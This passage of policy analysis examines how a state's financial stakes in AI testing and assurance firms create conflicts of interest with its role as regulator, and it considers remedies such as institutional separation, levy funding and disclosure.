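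The state can also have a conflict of interest over assurance firms. Suppose the £100m example fund holds shares in a weak testing firm, and withdrawing that firm's accreditation would cut the fund's value to £95m. The state would lose £5m if it had supplied £20m of first-loss capital, £3.75m if it had guaranteed 75% of investors' losses, and £1m if it had invested £20m pro rata. It would lose nothing if it had lent half the fund's money and was first in line to be repaid. The instruments that best protect investors from moderate losses therefore give the state the most reason to be lenient with weak assessors.

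A government that owned testing firms might also make testing compulsory sooner, because doing so would raise the value of its shares. That could be good for safety, unless officials wrote the requirement to fit the tests their own firms sold.

Governments can limit these conflicts by keeping the body that holds the shares separate from the one that regulates. The separation is stronger if a levy funds the regulator, because ministers then have less control over its budget. Publishing the size of each stake would let outsiders look for favouritism, but Britain did not publish the size of its stake in Callosum. Grants and purchases avoid most of the problem, because the state loses no more money if a firm it has already paid later fails.
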